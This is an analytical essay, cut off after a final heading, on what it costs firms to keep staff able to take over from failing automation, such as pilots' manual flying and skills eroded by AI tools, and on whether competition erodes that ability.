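# The cost of keeping people able to take over from automation, and whether competition erodes it

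## What fallback skill is, what it costs and who pays

Fallback skill is people's ability to do a task when the automation that normally does it fails or is unavailable. Engineers call it reversionary capability, because control reverts to a person. Pilots need it when an autopilot disconnects, nurses when the electronic records go down, and programmers when a coding assistant produces code that does not work. People lose abilities they do not use, so an organisation that automates a task but wants its staff to remain able to do it has to pay for practice. It can buy simulator time, employ more people than normal operations require, or have staff do some of the real work without automation, which is slower.

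People disagree about whether organisations will keep paying for fallback skill when their rivals do not have to. Some think competition will erode it unless every rival is subject to a competence mandate, a binding rule that staff must stay at a stated level of skill or training. Others think firms will keep the skill they need without a rule, because they have enough to lose from a failure. A third view is that much of this skill is not worth its cost and nobody should regret losing it. All three views depend on how much the skill costs and who ultimately pays.

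### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France airliner flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. The trouble probably began when ice crystals blocked the three Pitot probes, which measure airspeed. Without speed data, the autopilot disengaged, and two copilots had to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude while the captain was resting. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *AF 447 Final Report Highlights Pilots' Training* (2012), the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, concluded that the disconnection startled the copilots, that they had difficulty handling the aircraft, and that they had no training in flying it manually at such heights. The trade outlet FlightGlobal quotes the final report as attributing the pilot's excessive control inputs to startle and emotional shock, a problem that the lack of high-altitude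 training "amplified".

So the automation failed in a way engineers already knew about, and the people who should have been the fallback could not do the job. The copilots had never learned this kind of flying, so this was not quite skill decay, which means losing an ability through lack of use. An organisation can lack fallback skill because of decay, or because the machine was already doing the task when its people arrived and they never learned it. Regular practice deals with decay, but people who never had the skill need proper initial training, which usually costs a good deal more.

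Recent studies of AI tools show both skills that never formed and skills that decayed. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026), a theoretical paper on how firms should divide work between people and AI, collects several of these studies. High-school students with an unrestricted AI tutor solved more practice problems than their classmates, then scored lower than them once the tutor was removed. Programmers who relied on AI to learn a new software library gained little speed on average and were worse at reading and debugging code unaided. These are mostly cases of skills that never formed. The paper's best evidence of decay in people who were already skilled is that experienced endoscopists found fewer precancerous growths on their own after a period of routine work with AI.

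### Why better automation makes it worse

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of the problem, is about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new level of output smoothly, with few adjustments, while an inexperienced operator makes the output swing above and below the target. These physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the fine judgement of how much to adjust and when. A formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring the automation may therefore perform like a novice when they have to take over.

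Knowledge also fades without use. People quickly recall what they use often, and they come to understand a plant by acting on it and seeing what happens, which is hard to reproduce in a classroom. Operators in manual control also keep a mental picture of what the process is doing and is about to do. Bainbridge notes that they might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build that picture. An operator responding to an alarm starts without it, and the task calls for more skill than usual because the automation has probably handed over control when something is wrong.

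Together, these points explain the irony in the title, which is that reliable automation removes the practice people need when it fails. Bainbridge concludes the discussion of training by suggesting that the most successful systems, those that rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training people. This is awkward for a manager, because spending on training looks increasingly wasteful as failures become rarer.

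Bainbridge reports a concern that the operators of the day, who had run their plants by hand before automation, were bringing old skills to the new job, and that later generations could not be expected to have them. If so, the first generation's fallback skill is nearly free, because they learned it in the old manual job. Replacing that skill starts to cost money when those operators retire, which may be decades after the decision to automate and well after anyone has stopped comparing automated with manual operation.

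Bainbridge's paper is a short argument resting on earlier laboratory and plant studies. It contains no measurement of how fast skill fades in any particular plant, and it does not claim that every process needs a human fallback. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the straightforward answer is to let the machine shut itself down. An aircraft in the air has no such option. For processes like that, Bainbridge proposes letting operators take hands-on control for a short period in each shift, and if managers find the suggestion laughable, then they must provide simulator practice. (The operators of one automated plant seem to have found their own solution: they switched the process to manual on the night shift unless management was present.)

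### Simulator time

A full flight simulator is a moving replica of a particular aircraft's cockpit, approved by a regulator for training and checking pilots. GAO's *Flight Simulators* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, counts 1,181 flight simulators under American oversight at the end of 2025, up from 190 in 1990. About 73% are full flight simulators, and the rest are simpler devices that mostly need no motion system. Preserving manual flying is only one reason airlines buy simulators. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, considers them more cost-effective for training than real aircraft, because a crew can practise many scenarios in one session, including ones too dangerous to try in the air.

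Some skills need a more faithful simulator than others. Bainbridge thought that a very primitive one could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that fast and accurate reactions need high fidelity, which makes the expense unavoidable. People cannot rehearse a fault on a simulator if nobody has foreseen it, so training for such faults has to aim at general strategies. This makes it harder to say when people have had enough training.

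A modest increase in simulator training would cost $1.8 million a year for an airline with 1,000 pilots and 10 million passengers a year. This would give each pilot four more hours a year, roughly one extra session. All the inputs here are assumptions. Pilots train in pairs, so 4,000 pilot hours need 2,000 hours of simulator time, which costs $1 million at $500 an hour. Paying the pilots $200 an hour while they train adds $800,000. The total comes to 18 cents a passenger, or 3.6% of the airline's profit if it earns $5 on each passenger.

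Published figures can replace two of these guesses. FAA's *Labor Cost Factors*, a guide to estimating the cost of aviation rules, puts the average salary of a scheduled-airline pilot at $257,840 in 2023, before benefits. That is about $258 an hour over 1,000 flying hours, the most that US rules allow an airline pilot in a year. Over an ordinary 2,080-hour working year it is $124 an hour, so the $200 was a fair middle value. The usual source for airline profits is the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body. S&P Global's *Airline industry profits to halve in 2026 on Middle East fuel shock* (2026) gives IATA's June forecast as $4.50 a passenger.

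| | All inputs assumed | With published rates |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, per hour | $500 | $500 (still assumed) |
| Pilot pay, per hour | $200 | $258 (from FAA salary data) |
| Yearly cost of the programme | $1.8 million | $2.03 million |
| Cost per passenger | 18 cents | 20 cents |
| Net profit per passenger | $5 | $4.50 (S&P Global) |
| Share of profit | 3.6% | 4.5% |

The simulator price is the weakest part of this calculation. If an hour costs $1,000, the published-rate estimate rises to about $3 million, or 30 cents a passenger. The calculation also omits instructors, hotels, pilots' benefits and the flights that pilots could have flown instead. The number of passengers per pilot also varies widely, and a long-haul airline with half as many passengers per pilot would pay twice as much per passenger.

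Even with perfect inputs, the programme's share of profit would change from year to year. IATA (2025) forecast in December that airlines would make $7.90 a passenger in 2026. Six months later, after fuel prices jumped, the forecast was $4.50, compared with $9.10 for 2025. The same $2.03 million programme would have taken 2.2% of profit in 2025 and takes 4.5% in 2026. IATA's *Profits and Margins to Shrink in 2026* (2026) forecasts an industry net margin of 2.0% of revenue for the year, so a cost of twenty cents a passenger, though trivial to the passenger, is not quite trivial to the airline.

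### Redundant staff

Redundant staff are people employed beyond what normal automated operation needs, so that work can continue by hand. They cost much more than simulator hours because the employer pays them all year. If the airline in the example employed 2% more pilots, the 20 extra salaries would cost $5.2 million a year before benefits, or 52 cents a passenger. That is more than twice the cost of the simulator programme.

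Hiring pilots also means training some of those already employed. The FAA guide gives the example of an airline with 2,000 pilots that needs 40 more. Half the new posts are for captains, and under the usual seniority rules first officers (copilots) move up to fill them. If the airline flies one type of aircraft, 20 first officers train as captains and 40 recruits train as first officers, for a total of 60 training sessions. With two types of aircraft, pilots also move from the junior type to the senior one, and the total rises to 100. With four types, it is 180. An initial type rating, the qualification to fly a specific type of aircraft, costs between $7,000 and $20,000. If each of the 180 sessions cost as much as a rating, the total would be between about $1.3 million and $3.6 million.

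The FAA's example concerns rules such as limits on duty time, not automation, but the arithmetic is the same whatever the reason for hiring. Only part of the cost of spare people should be attributed to fallback skill, because they also cover sickness, delays and busy days, and an employer may want some of them anyway. If the automation does their work too, they need practice to stay skilled, like everybody else.

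### Manual practice

Manual practice is doing real or simulated work without the automation to keep the skill, which makes output slower or poorer. Practising on real work may require no extra spending, but less work gets done. People who write about AI competition would call this a safety tax, meaning money, time or performance that an actor gives up to be safer and that a rival can save by not doing the same.

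Singh and colleagues model this cost. A firm decides how much of the work to route through a person whose unaided output falls short of the AI's. More human involvement lowers output today but leaves the person more skilled tomorrow. In the simplest version of the model, that skill is worth having only because the AI sometimes fails. Progress in AI weakens the case for involving people in two ways. A more capable system widens the gap between the AI's output and the person's, so each hour of involvement loses more output, and a more reliable system makes the fallback less likely to be needed. But reliability also affects learning, since people in the model learn best alongside a system that mostly works and occasionally fails.

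Suppose an employer or regulator requires people to do 5% of their work without AI. It makes a big difference whether this means 5% of their hours or 5% of their tasks.

Suppose an hours rule has people work a share *p* of their hours by hand, and they work *k* times faster with AI. Output falls to (1 − *p*) + *p*/*k* of what it would be with AI throughout. With *p* at 5%, the loss is 2.5% when AI doubles speed and 4.5% when it multiplies speed by ten. However fast the AI becomes, the loss cannot exceed 5%, because at worst the practice hours produce nothing.

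Under a task rule, people do a share *p* of tasks without AI. If AI makes work *k* times faster, the same work then takes (1 − *p*) + *pk* times as long as it would with AI doing every task. When *p* is 5%, the work takes 5% longer if AI doubles speed and 45% longer if it multiplies speed by ten. The increase has no upper limit as *k* grows.

| AI multiplies speed by | Output lost if 5% of hours are by hand | Extra time if 5% of tasks are by hand |
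|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5% | 5% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 45% |
| 100 | 4.95% | 495% |

The task rule gives people more practice. With a tenfold speed-up, the 5% of tasks takes up about a third of all working time, or nearly 14 hours of a 40-hour week, compared with two hours under the hours rule. But programmers don't forget how to debug any faster because the AI has become quicker, so most of those extra hours are hard to justify as maintaining skills. A rule written as a share of tasks might look harmless when an employer adopts it but become intolerable three model generations later, because the required practice takes up a larger share of working time as the AI gets faster.

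This assumes that people's time is what limits output and that hand work is slower but no worse. The loss is smaller if the AI can carry on by itself while somebody practises. If hand work contains more mistakes and a customer or patient receives it, the loss is larger and includes more than time.

Institutions already use several versions of such rules. Singh and colleagues list AI-free settings, a minimum number of cases that a worker must handle unaided before getting access to the AI, access in stages, and requiring workers to commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem themselves before they use AI. Handling a minimum number of cases takes up time only once and suits people who have yet to acquire the skill. Committing to a judgement first is closer to a task rule that covers every task. It may take only a minute per case,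 but that minute becomes a larger share of the work as the rest speeds up.

### Why competitive firms do not pay for general training

The economic theory of who pays for training starts with a 1962 result by the economist Gary Becker. General training teaches skills that are equally useful to other employers, so a rival can hire the trained worker. Becker concluded that a profit-seeking firm in a competitive labour market would provide such training only if it bore none of the cost.

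Suppose a $10,000 course raises the value a worker can produce at any firm from $50,000 to $55,000 a year. After the course, rivals will offer her up to $55,000. Her employer will lose her if it keeps paying $50,000, and if it raises her wage to $55,000, it has no margin left to recover the $10,000. The worker gets the whole return as higher wages, so she, rather than her employer, has a reason to pay for the course. She can do so by accepting $40,000 during the training year.

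Becker (1962), in *Investment in Human Capital*, writes the general condition for a firm that trains in the first period as

MP′₀ + G = W₀ + C

Here MP′₀ is what the worker could have produced in the training period without spending time on training, W₀ is her wage in that period, C is the full cost of training including the lost output, and G is the present value of what the firm later gains by paying her less than she produces. When the training is perfectly general, competition raises her later wage to what she produces, so G is zero. Her wage during training is then W₀ = MP′₀ − C, which means she bears the whole cost.

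A worker has no reason to finance training alone if it is useful only at the firm providing it, because no other employer will pay her more for it. The firm does not want to finance it alone either, because it loses its investment if she quits. In Becker's account, they share the cost in the same proportions as they share the return. Most training is partly general and partly specific to the firm, and the firm's share of the cost grows with how specific the training is. An operator's feel for one unusual plant is largely specific, so the plant's owner has a reason to help pay for it, while manual flying on a common type of airliner is almost entirely general.

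Becker rejected an older argument that firms undertrain because competitors poach the people they have trained. Poaching hurts a firm only if the firm paid for the training, and it can shift that cost to trainees. He also argued that a skill differs from an unpatented invention because nobody can use it without the permission of the person who has it. His result therefore predicts that workers will pay for general training, not that it will disappear.

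Fallback skill fits this part of the theory badly. A trainee will accept lower pay for a skill that employers reward later, but an employer whose automation works nearly all the time may not reward it much. The airline's four hours also go to people already on full salary, year after year, so there is no obvious training wage to cut. Part of the benefit goes to passengers. This is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person deciding. Under Becker's reasoning, neither the firm nor the pilot has a motive to pay for that part.

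Real labour markets are also less competitive than the model. *Do Some Employers Share the Costs and Benefits of General Training?* examines whether, contrary to Becker's proposition, some employers pay part of the cost in practice. Singh and colleagues cite later theoretical work in which employers do, because labour market frictions compress wages. Training then raises a worker's pay by less than it raises her output, and the firm keeps some of the difference.

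### Who pays in practice

The operator usually pays to maintain skills that staff already have. US airline pilots must take recurrent training twice a year, for one to three days at a time, with at least one simulator session. During training, the airline pays their salaries but cannot use them for flights. It does this partly because rules require it, including the FAA's *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers*, which strengthened training in manual handling. Operators of business aircraft also pay. According to the FAA guide, simulator-based training to stay qualified and current costs about $26,000 per aircraft for the lightest jets and $131,000 for the heaviest.

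Trainees bear much of the cost of acquiring the skill. Until 2013 a first officer at a US airline needed a commercial licence and 250 flight hours, but since then the requirement has been an airline transport licence and 1,500 hours. Aspiring pilots commonly make up the difference by paying fees, taking out loans and working in poorly paid flying jobs. Medical trainees bear the cost through lower pay. Becker's example of general training is a doctor who interns at one hospital and can then use the skill at any other.

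A training repayment contract is another way to put the cost on the trainee. The employer pays for the training, and the worker agrees to repay some or all of it if she leaves within a set time. The amount she owes often shrinks with each month she stays. In Becker's terms, the contract makes a general skill temporarily specific, because she can no longer take it to a rival for nothing. A firm can then finance training it would otherwise refuse, and a worker without savings can get a qualification she could not have bought. The objection is that the debt also holds her in a bad job and gives the employer less reason to raise her pay or improve her conditions. These contracts suit a single expensive course with a clear price, but not a few hours of practice every year, where the sums are small and the obligation would never end.

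Taxpayers have long paid for skills that private employers then use. Becker reported that well over 90% of US commercial airline pilots of his time had received much of their training in the armed forces. The military paid for a good part of that training, then offered less than civilian wages and lost many of the people it had trained. Doctors are the largest present-day case. In the United States, Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, helps teaching hospitals pay for residents' salaries and supervision, and also pays those hospitals more for treating patients. Becker's theory would leave the cost of training with the residents, who still bear part of it by working long hours for modest pay. But Medicare's money supports doctors who are learning, not qualified doctors who need to stay in practice at tasks that a machine has since taken over.

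Insurers mostly pay when the skill turns out to be missing. An airline's liability insurers pay much of the compensation after a crash and recover such losses over time through premiums. Because poor training can cost them money, some also inspect the firms they cover.

Customers pay to the extent that the operator can raise its prices. Nobody seems to have measured this for training, but fuel offers a comparison. AviationPros' *Fuel Shock Cuts Global Airline Profit Forecast in Half, IATA Warns* (2026) reports that the industry's fuel bill will rise by nearly $100 billion this year, and quotes IATA's Willie Walsh as saying that fares are going up while airlines still absorb part of the increase. IATA expects profits to fall by $22 billion over the same period. On those forecasts, airlines absorb roughly a fifth of the extra cost, and the rest is covered by higher fares or savings elsewhere.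 The comparison is rough because the war behind the fuel shock also disrupted traffic. Fuel costs are also probably easier to pass on than training costs, because every airline buys fuel and they can all raise fares at about the same time. If one airline alone buys four more simulator hours, its rivals' costs stay the same, and its passengers cannot tell from the cabin how well the pilots fly by hand.

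## The case that competition wears the skill away

An airline that cancels extra simulator hours saves money immediately, about $2 million a year for the airline with 1,000 pilots. Its pilots gradually get worse at flying by hand, but they seldom have to do it, so years may pass before it matters. If it does lead to an accident, passengers and their families bear much of the loss. People who think competition erodes fallback skill therefore expect most firms in this position to cancel the training, and they expect a firm that keeps it to lose business to those that cancel.

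Dropping practice can also improve the work in the short run, when the AI does the job better than the person. Singh and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of experiments which found that people working with AI often did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, especially when that was the AI. A competitor that takes people out of the work may then offer better work at a lower price, at least until the AI fails.

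A firm's existing experts can hide the loss of skill until they retire, as could the first operators of the automated plants Bainbridge described. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* similarly argues that senior professionals get good results from AI because their earlier work taught them what to ask and where a confident answer is likely to be wrong, and that AI now lets their juniors skip that work.

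Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, calls a related problem "capability masking". Managers see AI output that looks like a skilled person's work, conclude that they no longer need the skill, and hire fewer people. Wages are among the most visible costs on a balance sheet, but the balance sheet doesn't record lost judgement or lost knowledge of old systems. The paper synthesises other people's research and does not measure how often this happens. It draws partly on a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI but believed it had sped them up. The tools in that trial are long out of date, so the slowdown may no longer hold, but the trial shows that skilled people can misjudge how a tool affects their work.

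### A game with two firms

Suppose two firms compete, and each decides whether to keep paying for manual practice. Their profits, in arbitrary units, are as follows.

| | Rival keeps practice | Rival drops practice |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps practice** | Firm 10, rival 10 | Firm 6, rival 12 |
| **Firm drops practice** | Firm 12, rival 6 | Firm 8, rival 8 |

If the rival keeps practice, the firm earns 12 by dropping it and 10 by keeping it. If the rival drops practice, the firm earns 8 by dropping it and 6 by keeping it. Dropping practice earns the firm 2 more either way, so both firms drop it and earn 8 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Unless the firms expect to meet again and can retaliate, a promise to keep practising doesn't solve it, because each firm still gains 2 by breaking the promise.

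Each firm that drops practice raises its own profit by 2 and lowers its rival's by 4. The rival might lose some of that 4 because customers move to the cheaper firm. It might also lose some because an accident frightens customers away from the whole industry, or because skilled people it could have hired are no longer available.

A penalty can change the result. If a regulator has probability *q* of catching a firm that drops practice, and fines it *F* when caught, the expected fine is *q* × *F*. Dropping practice stops being worthwhile only when this exceeds 2. A fine of 10 is enough if the regulator catches more than one offender in five. If it catches one in twenty, the fine has to exceed 40, four times what a firm earns when everybody complies. A firm might go bankrupt before paying that much, so at some point only better inspection helps.

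Now suppose the rule binds only one of the firms. That firm keeps practice and earns 6, while its rival drops practice and earns 12. If the legislature repealed the rule, both would drop practice and the bound firm would earn 8, so it has a reason to lobby for repeal. It would earn 10 if the rule also covered its rival, so it would probably ask for that first. But the rival would resist, since its profit would fall from 12 to 10. If the rival operates in another country, the legislature may have no power over it, and could then help the bound firm only by repealing the rule.

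These numbers are invented, and they produce a dilemma because the firm that drops practice bears so little of the damage. Suppose dropping it also raised the firm's own expected accident costs by 3. The firm would then earn 9 instead of 12 against a rival that keeps practice, and 5 instead of 8 against one that doesn't. Keeping practice would be better in both cases, so neither firm would need a rule to make it do so.

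### Drift towards the boundary

In the game, managers make a single deliberate choice, but safety can also disappear in small steps that nobody regards as decisions about safety. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as having three boundaries: bankruptcy, an intolerable workload, and the limit of safe performance. Managers push for lower costs, which moves work away from bankruptcy, and staff look for easier ways to do the job, which moves it away from an intolerable workload. As people constantly try small variations in how they work, these two pressures very likely cause a steady drift towards the limit of safe performance.

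Hazardous systems usually have several layers of protection, which makes the drift harder to notice because if one layer weakens, the others still prevent an accident. Rasmussen expects such defences to degenerate over time when cost pressure dominates. Fallback skill is a good example because its absence has no effect while the automation works. Two departments can erode it through decisions that would each be reasonable without the other. A training department might trim simulator sessions on the assumption that crews get enough practice in flight, while the operations department tells crews to leave the autopilot on.

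Rasmussen's evidence comes from accidents. Before the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, people responsible for ship design, cargo, passenger numbers, scheduling and operation had each been trying to keep costs down, and none could see the combined effect of their decisions. Rasmussen reads the court reports on Zeebrugge, Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl as cases of organisations migrating towards an accident under pressure to be cost-effective in a competitive environment.

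All of these cases ended in disaster, so we cannot learn from them how many organisations felt the same pressure and stayed well back from the boundary. Chernobyl also fits poorly with the argument that competition is to blame, because the plant belonged to the Soviet state and had no commercial rivals. A budget or a production target can evidently create the pressure too. Rasmussen thinks safety campaigns can counter the pressure, but only while they continue. He puts more hope in making the boundary visible to the people doing the work and letting them learn to cope near it, which for a pilot would mean practising the difficult cases by hand.

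### The augmentation trap

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model one worker and a decision-maker who chooses how much that worker uses AI. If the worker has skill *S* and uses AI for a share *u* of the work, output is

(1 − *u*)*S* + (α + β*S* − γ*u*)*u*

The first term is the work the person does without AI. In the second, α is what the AI contributes regardless of who uses it, β is how much the user's skill improves the result, and γ reduces the value of each further use of AI, because people delegate the easiest tasks first. Skill grows with unaided work and declines with AI use. Someone who uses AI for half their work eventually has half the skill they could have had.

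A decision-maker who understands all this may still choose a policy that lowers output in the long run. The paper gives illustrative values for a tool that helps novices and experts equally. With those values, α set at 1, and a fully skilled person producing 1 unit by hand, the best policy at a discount rate of 10% a year is to use AI for 12.5% of the work. Output rises by 11% at first, because the worker still has all the old skill, but it falls below its original level after about seven years and settles 1.6% below it. The policy is still the best choice because, at that discount rate, the early gains are worth more than the permanent loss.

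Caosun and Aral call this a trap only when someone else decides how much the worker uses AI and the worker ends up worse off over a lifetime than if AI had never arrived. They exclude cases where the worker decides, because the worker could have declined to use AI. In their example, a manager who expects to stay three years has the worker use AI for 26% of the work, while a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 14%. The worker's skill settles at 75% of its potential under the manager's policy, compared with 86% under the worker's own, and the worker takes that weaker skill to the next job after the manager has left with the gains.

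A worker and a firm can be in conflict even if they look equally far ahead, because the worker may value skill for reasons unrelated to the firm's output, such as being able to find another job. Programmers in a city with many employers have more reason to resist deskilling than programmers in a company town, and they can threaten to leave.

The model contains no competitors, so it cannot show that competition causes the loss of skill. That conclusion requires a further assumption, that competitive pressure makes managers more impatient, which is plausible but not part of the result. The AI in the model also never fails, so skill is valuable only because it improves everyday output, and any value as a fallback would be additional. The numbers are illustrative rather than estimates from a workplace, and the model excludes AI use that builds more skill than it erodes. Caosun and Aral say that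 competition for workers might correct the trap or make it worse, and that finding out would require a model with several firms.

### Losses that fall on rivals

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models several firms. When a firm replaces a worker with AI, it keeps all the wages it saves. The worker then spends less, so every firm in the industry loses some revenue. With *N* equal firms, the one that automated bears only 1/*N* of that loss.

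Suppose AI can do a task for 30% of a worker's wage, saving 70 cents per dollar of wages, and the industry loses 35 cents in sales for every dollar of wages it cuts. A monopolist subtracts all 35 cents from the saving, while a firm in a two-firm industry subtracts 17.5 cents and a firm in a ten-firm industry subtracts 3.5. Each further task is harder to automate, so firms stop before replacing everyone. With these values, two firms automate one and a half times as many tasks as would maximise their joint profit, and a very large number of firms automate twice as many. Every firm can foresee this, but none does better by automating less, as in the two-firm game. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that voluntary agreements would not hold and that only a tax on automation, equal to the loss each firm ignores, would correct the incentive.

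The paper's conclusions come from a model, not from data on firms. The basic version has identical firms that choose once, fixed wages, and owners who spend nothing on the industry's products, though later versions relax several of these assumptions. The 35 cents comes from assuming that workers spend half their income on what their own industry sells and that 30% of lost wages are replaced. Hardly any industry sells that much to its own workers. The figure makes more sense for a whole economy, where each firm's share of the loss is close to zero.

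The harm in this model is lost consumer spending, not lost skill. The argument applies to fallback skill only if one firm's loss of skill also harms its rivals. Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*, argues that the firm itself bears most of the harm, because it has to manage without the skill. If that is right, the owners have good reason to prevent the loss, and the problem is getting managers to act in the owners' interest.

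Caosun and Aral describe a loss that spreads beyond the individual firm. If many firms let the same skill fade, the whole economy has fewer experts, including those who would have taught the next generation, and no single firm has an incentive to prevent this. How far the loss spreads depends on how general the skill is, in Becker's sense. The owner of an unusual plant bears most of the loss when its operators become less skilled at running it, whereas each airline that stops maintaining its pilots' manual flying skills leaves fewer capable pilots for other airlines to hire.

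### Putting a price on the loss

Catrinescu extends Caosun and Aral's model from one worker to a firm with junior and senior staff. AI can do a growing share of the work well with little human skill. The rest needs a senior, and a junior becomes a senior only by practising that harder work unaided. Juniors who delegate to AI practise it less, so too few become seniors to replace those who retire.

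The "adaptability tax" is the share of the firm's work that is lost because it needs a senior and none is available, minus whatever juniors can manage. Unlike a safety tax, it comes later, as a result of having let the skill go. In the baseline it is zero until 2032, but that result changes a good deal under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Work lost in 2035 | Work lost in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
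| Baseline, manager with a three-year horizon | 1.5% | 9.1% |
| Manager with a ten-year horizon | 0.8% | 5.7% |
| More productive AI | 4.6% | 19.9% |
| AI to which people can delegate more work | 6.5% | 26.4% |
| Juniors do a fifth of the harder work unaided | 4.1% | 4.7% |

For a team that had ten seniors and fourteen juniors in 2022, the baseline saving in 2035 is €367,000 a year, about a fifth of the wage bill. The lost work is worth €26,000, though Catrinescu regards this as a lower bound because the work that needs seniors tends to be the most valuable. The team's capacity for work that AI cannot do has fallen by 41%, but the accounts don't show this, so a manager looking at the figures for 2035 would think the policy a success.

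The last row of the table shows the effect of having juniors do some of the harder work unaided, which is a form of manual practice. The firm loses more output than in the baseline in 2035 but much less in 2050. It also pays about €60,000 more in wages in 2035. An owner who expects to hold the firm for decades might accept that, but a manager on a three-year contract probably wouldn't.

The discount rate makes an enormous difference to the later losses. With highly productive AI that can also take on more of the work, the present value of the lost output, per unit of the firm's work, is below €1,000 at the manager's rate of 33% a year. It is €36,000 at the worker's 10%, and €190,000 at a social rate of 2%. (The savings would be worth more at the lower rates too, so these figures do not prove that the firm loses overall.)

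These dates and percentages are weak forecasts because most of the model's inputs are assumed. Catrinescu sets the productivity gains to match published experiments with AI tools, but assumes how quickly people adopt AI, how much skill a senior needs, how quickly staff retire and how much of the work AI could already cover in 2022. The rate at which AI companies turn expert knowledge into model capabilities is also assumed, since nobody has measured it. In the model, the number of senior staff falls by 7% to 14% by mid-2026, but payroll data show employment of experienced workers flat or rising in the occupations most exposed to AI. Catrinescu attributes the mismatch to firms holding on to staff and to growing demand. The tax would also be smaller if juniors could learn the harder work by using AI and being held responsible for its mistakes, which remains an open question.

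### Whether people can relearn the skill

Competition does less harm if firms can rebuild the skill when they need it. In Caosun and Aral's model, a worker who returns to unaided work regains half of lost skill in about 2.3 years. A firm could then stop practice and resume it if necessary.

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, reach a much grimmer result by assuming that people need some skill to learn more, so anyone who has lost nearly all of it recovers extremely slowly. In their simulations, people keep over 80% of their capability while the AI scores below 0.80 on a scale where 1 is a human expert. Capability collapses when the AI scores around 0.85, and at 0.90 only 16% is left. Requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI leaves them with 92% more capability than the simulated baseline.

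The evidence for that threshold is thin. Park and colleagues set the rate of forgetting separately for education, endoscopy, navigation and aviation, using one result for each, so the model was almost certain to fit. For aviation, they treat a finding that 38% of pilots failed a task as though pilots had lost 38% of their capability. They also fit the model to school mathematics scores in 15 countries, using internet adoption as a proxy for delegation to technology. The fit is good, but many other things affect school results over two decades, and schoolchildren's mathematics scores are weak evidence of how quickly a trained operator could relearn a job.

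*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) describes another way the loss could become hard to reverse. People in the model choose between working alone and working with AI, and tend to copy whoever is doing better. As AI use spreads, average skill falls, which makes working alone less attractive. In one example, most people switch to AI when its benefit rises to about 0.93, on a scale where fully skilled unaided work is worth 1. They do not switch back until it falls to about 0.33. Between those values, a population could remain stuck in either state, depending on its history.

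This happens only if the loss of skill outweighs an opposing effect, the fall in the value of AI-assisted work as more people produce similar things. The erosion of skill is also weaker when people stick with one way of working, because those who keep working without AI stay skilled. Frigerio and colleagues use theory and simulation, and they study individuals who have no employer to order them to practise. If firms behaved similarly, though, a competence mandate introduced after the skill had gone would cost much more than one that preserved it.

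### Why a far-sighted firm might still cut

Some firms would surely foresee the loss of skill and prevent it, but foresight does not make a firm count losses that fall on others. An airline may know exactly how much its training cuts raise the risk to passengers, or how much they shrink the pool of pilots for other airlines, and still leave most of that harm out of its calculation.

Foreseeing a loss also doesn't make a decision-maker patient enough to avoid it. The one in the worked example knew that AI would eventually lower output permanently, but adopted it anyway because the gains came first. Even Catrinescu's manager with a ten-year horizon loses 5.7% of the firm's work by 2050.

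A patient firm may not survive long enough to benefit from keeping up practice. Suppose each firm in the two-firm game needs a profit of 7 to repay its lenders. A firm that keeps up practice while its rival drops it earns 6 and goes bankrupt, however valuable its skill would have been later. If both drop practice, each earns 8 and survives. Firms with thin margins and heavy debts are most at risk.

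A firm might also plan to hire skilled people from its rivals if it needs them. This is sensible for one firm and works as long as enough of the others keep training their staff.

The manager who makes the cut may not be the one who would benefit from holding back. Caosun and Aral suggest tying managers' pay to the later skills of the people they supervised, for example with bonuses that vest over several years. A firm can do that without a rule that binds its rivals. If managers' short horizons are the main cause, owners can repair much of the damage themselves, and the argument for a competence mandate has to rest on losses that fall outside the firm and on rivals who would drive a careful firm out of business.

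## The case that self-interest keeps enough of the skill

An employer can have selfish reasons to pay for manual practice. It loses money whenever the automation fails and nobody can do the work, and it may also face lawsuits and higher insurance premiums. Good staff may avoid a job that lets their skills fade. A firm that cuts practice may also provoke its rivals into doing the same. People who find these motives convincing can accept that competition pushes firms to cut practice, but they think a firm bears enough of the loss itself to keep a reasonable amount of skill.

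### Needing the fallback

Take the airline that could buy extra simulator training for about $2 million a year. If a crash would cost it $500 million that no insurer covers, the training pays for itself by preventing one crash every 250 years. The airline could be indifferent to its passengers' lives and still find this a good investment. (The $500 million is an assumption, and whether four more hours a year would prevent that many crashes is another matter.)

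Singh and colleagues calculate how much practice a firm would choose for this reason alone. Their model has two periods, and any practice happens in the first. In the second, the firm hands everything to the AI because there is no later period to prepare for.

The firm picks a target level of skill and gives each person just enough practice to reach it. In the paper's illustration, the AI initially produces 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and fails 45% of the time in the first period and 35% in the second. With those values, the formula gives a target of about 0.25. The firm involves people as fully as it can if they start below about 0.22, and gives no practice to anyone who starts above about 0.29. It wants a passable substitute, and training the least skilled is the cheapest way to get one, because they have the most to learn and their wages rise least as they improve.

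With the other values unchanged, practice drops to zero once the firm expects the AI to fail less than about 10% of the time in the second period. Much automation is already far more reliable than that. But the model includes only the output lost on failed tasks, and a failure in flight does far more damage than the loss of one flight's revenue, so an airline should keep its pilots in practice even at much lower failure rates. For a firm that uses AI to write marketing copy, lost output is probably a fair measure of the damage, and self-interest gives the firm little reason to keep its writers in practice.

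### Jobs that build skill

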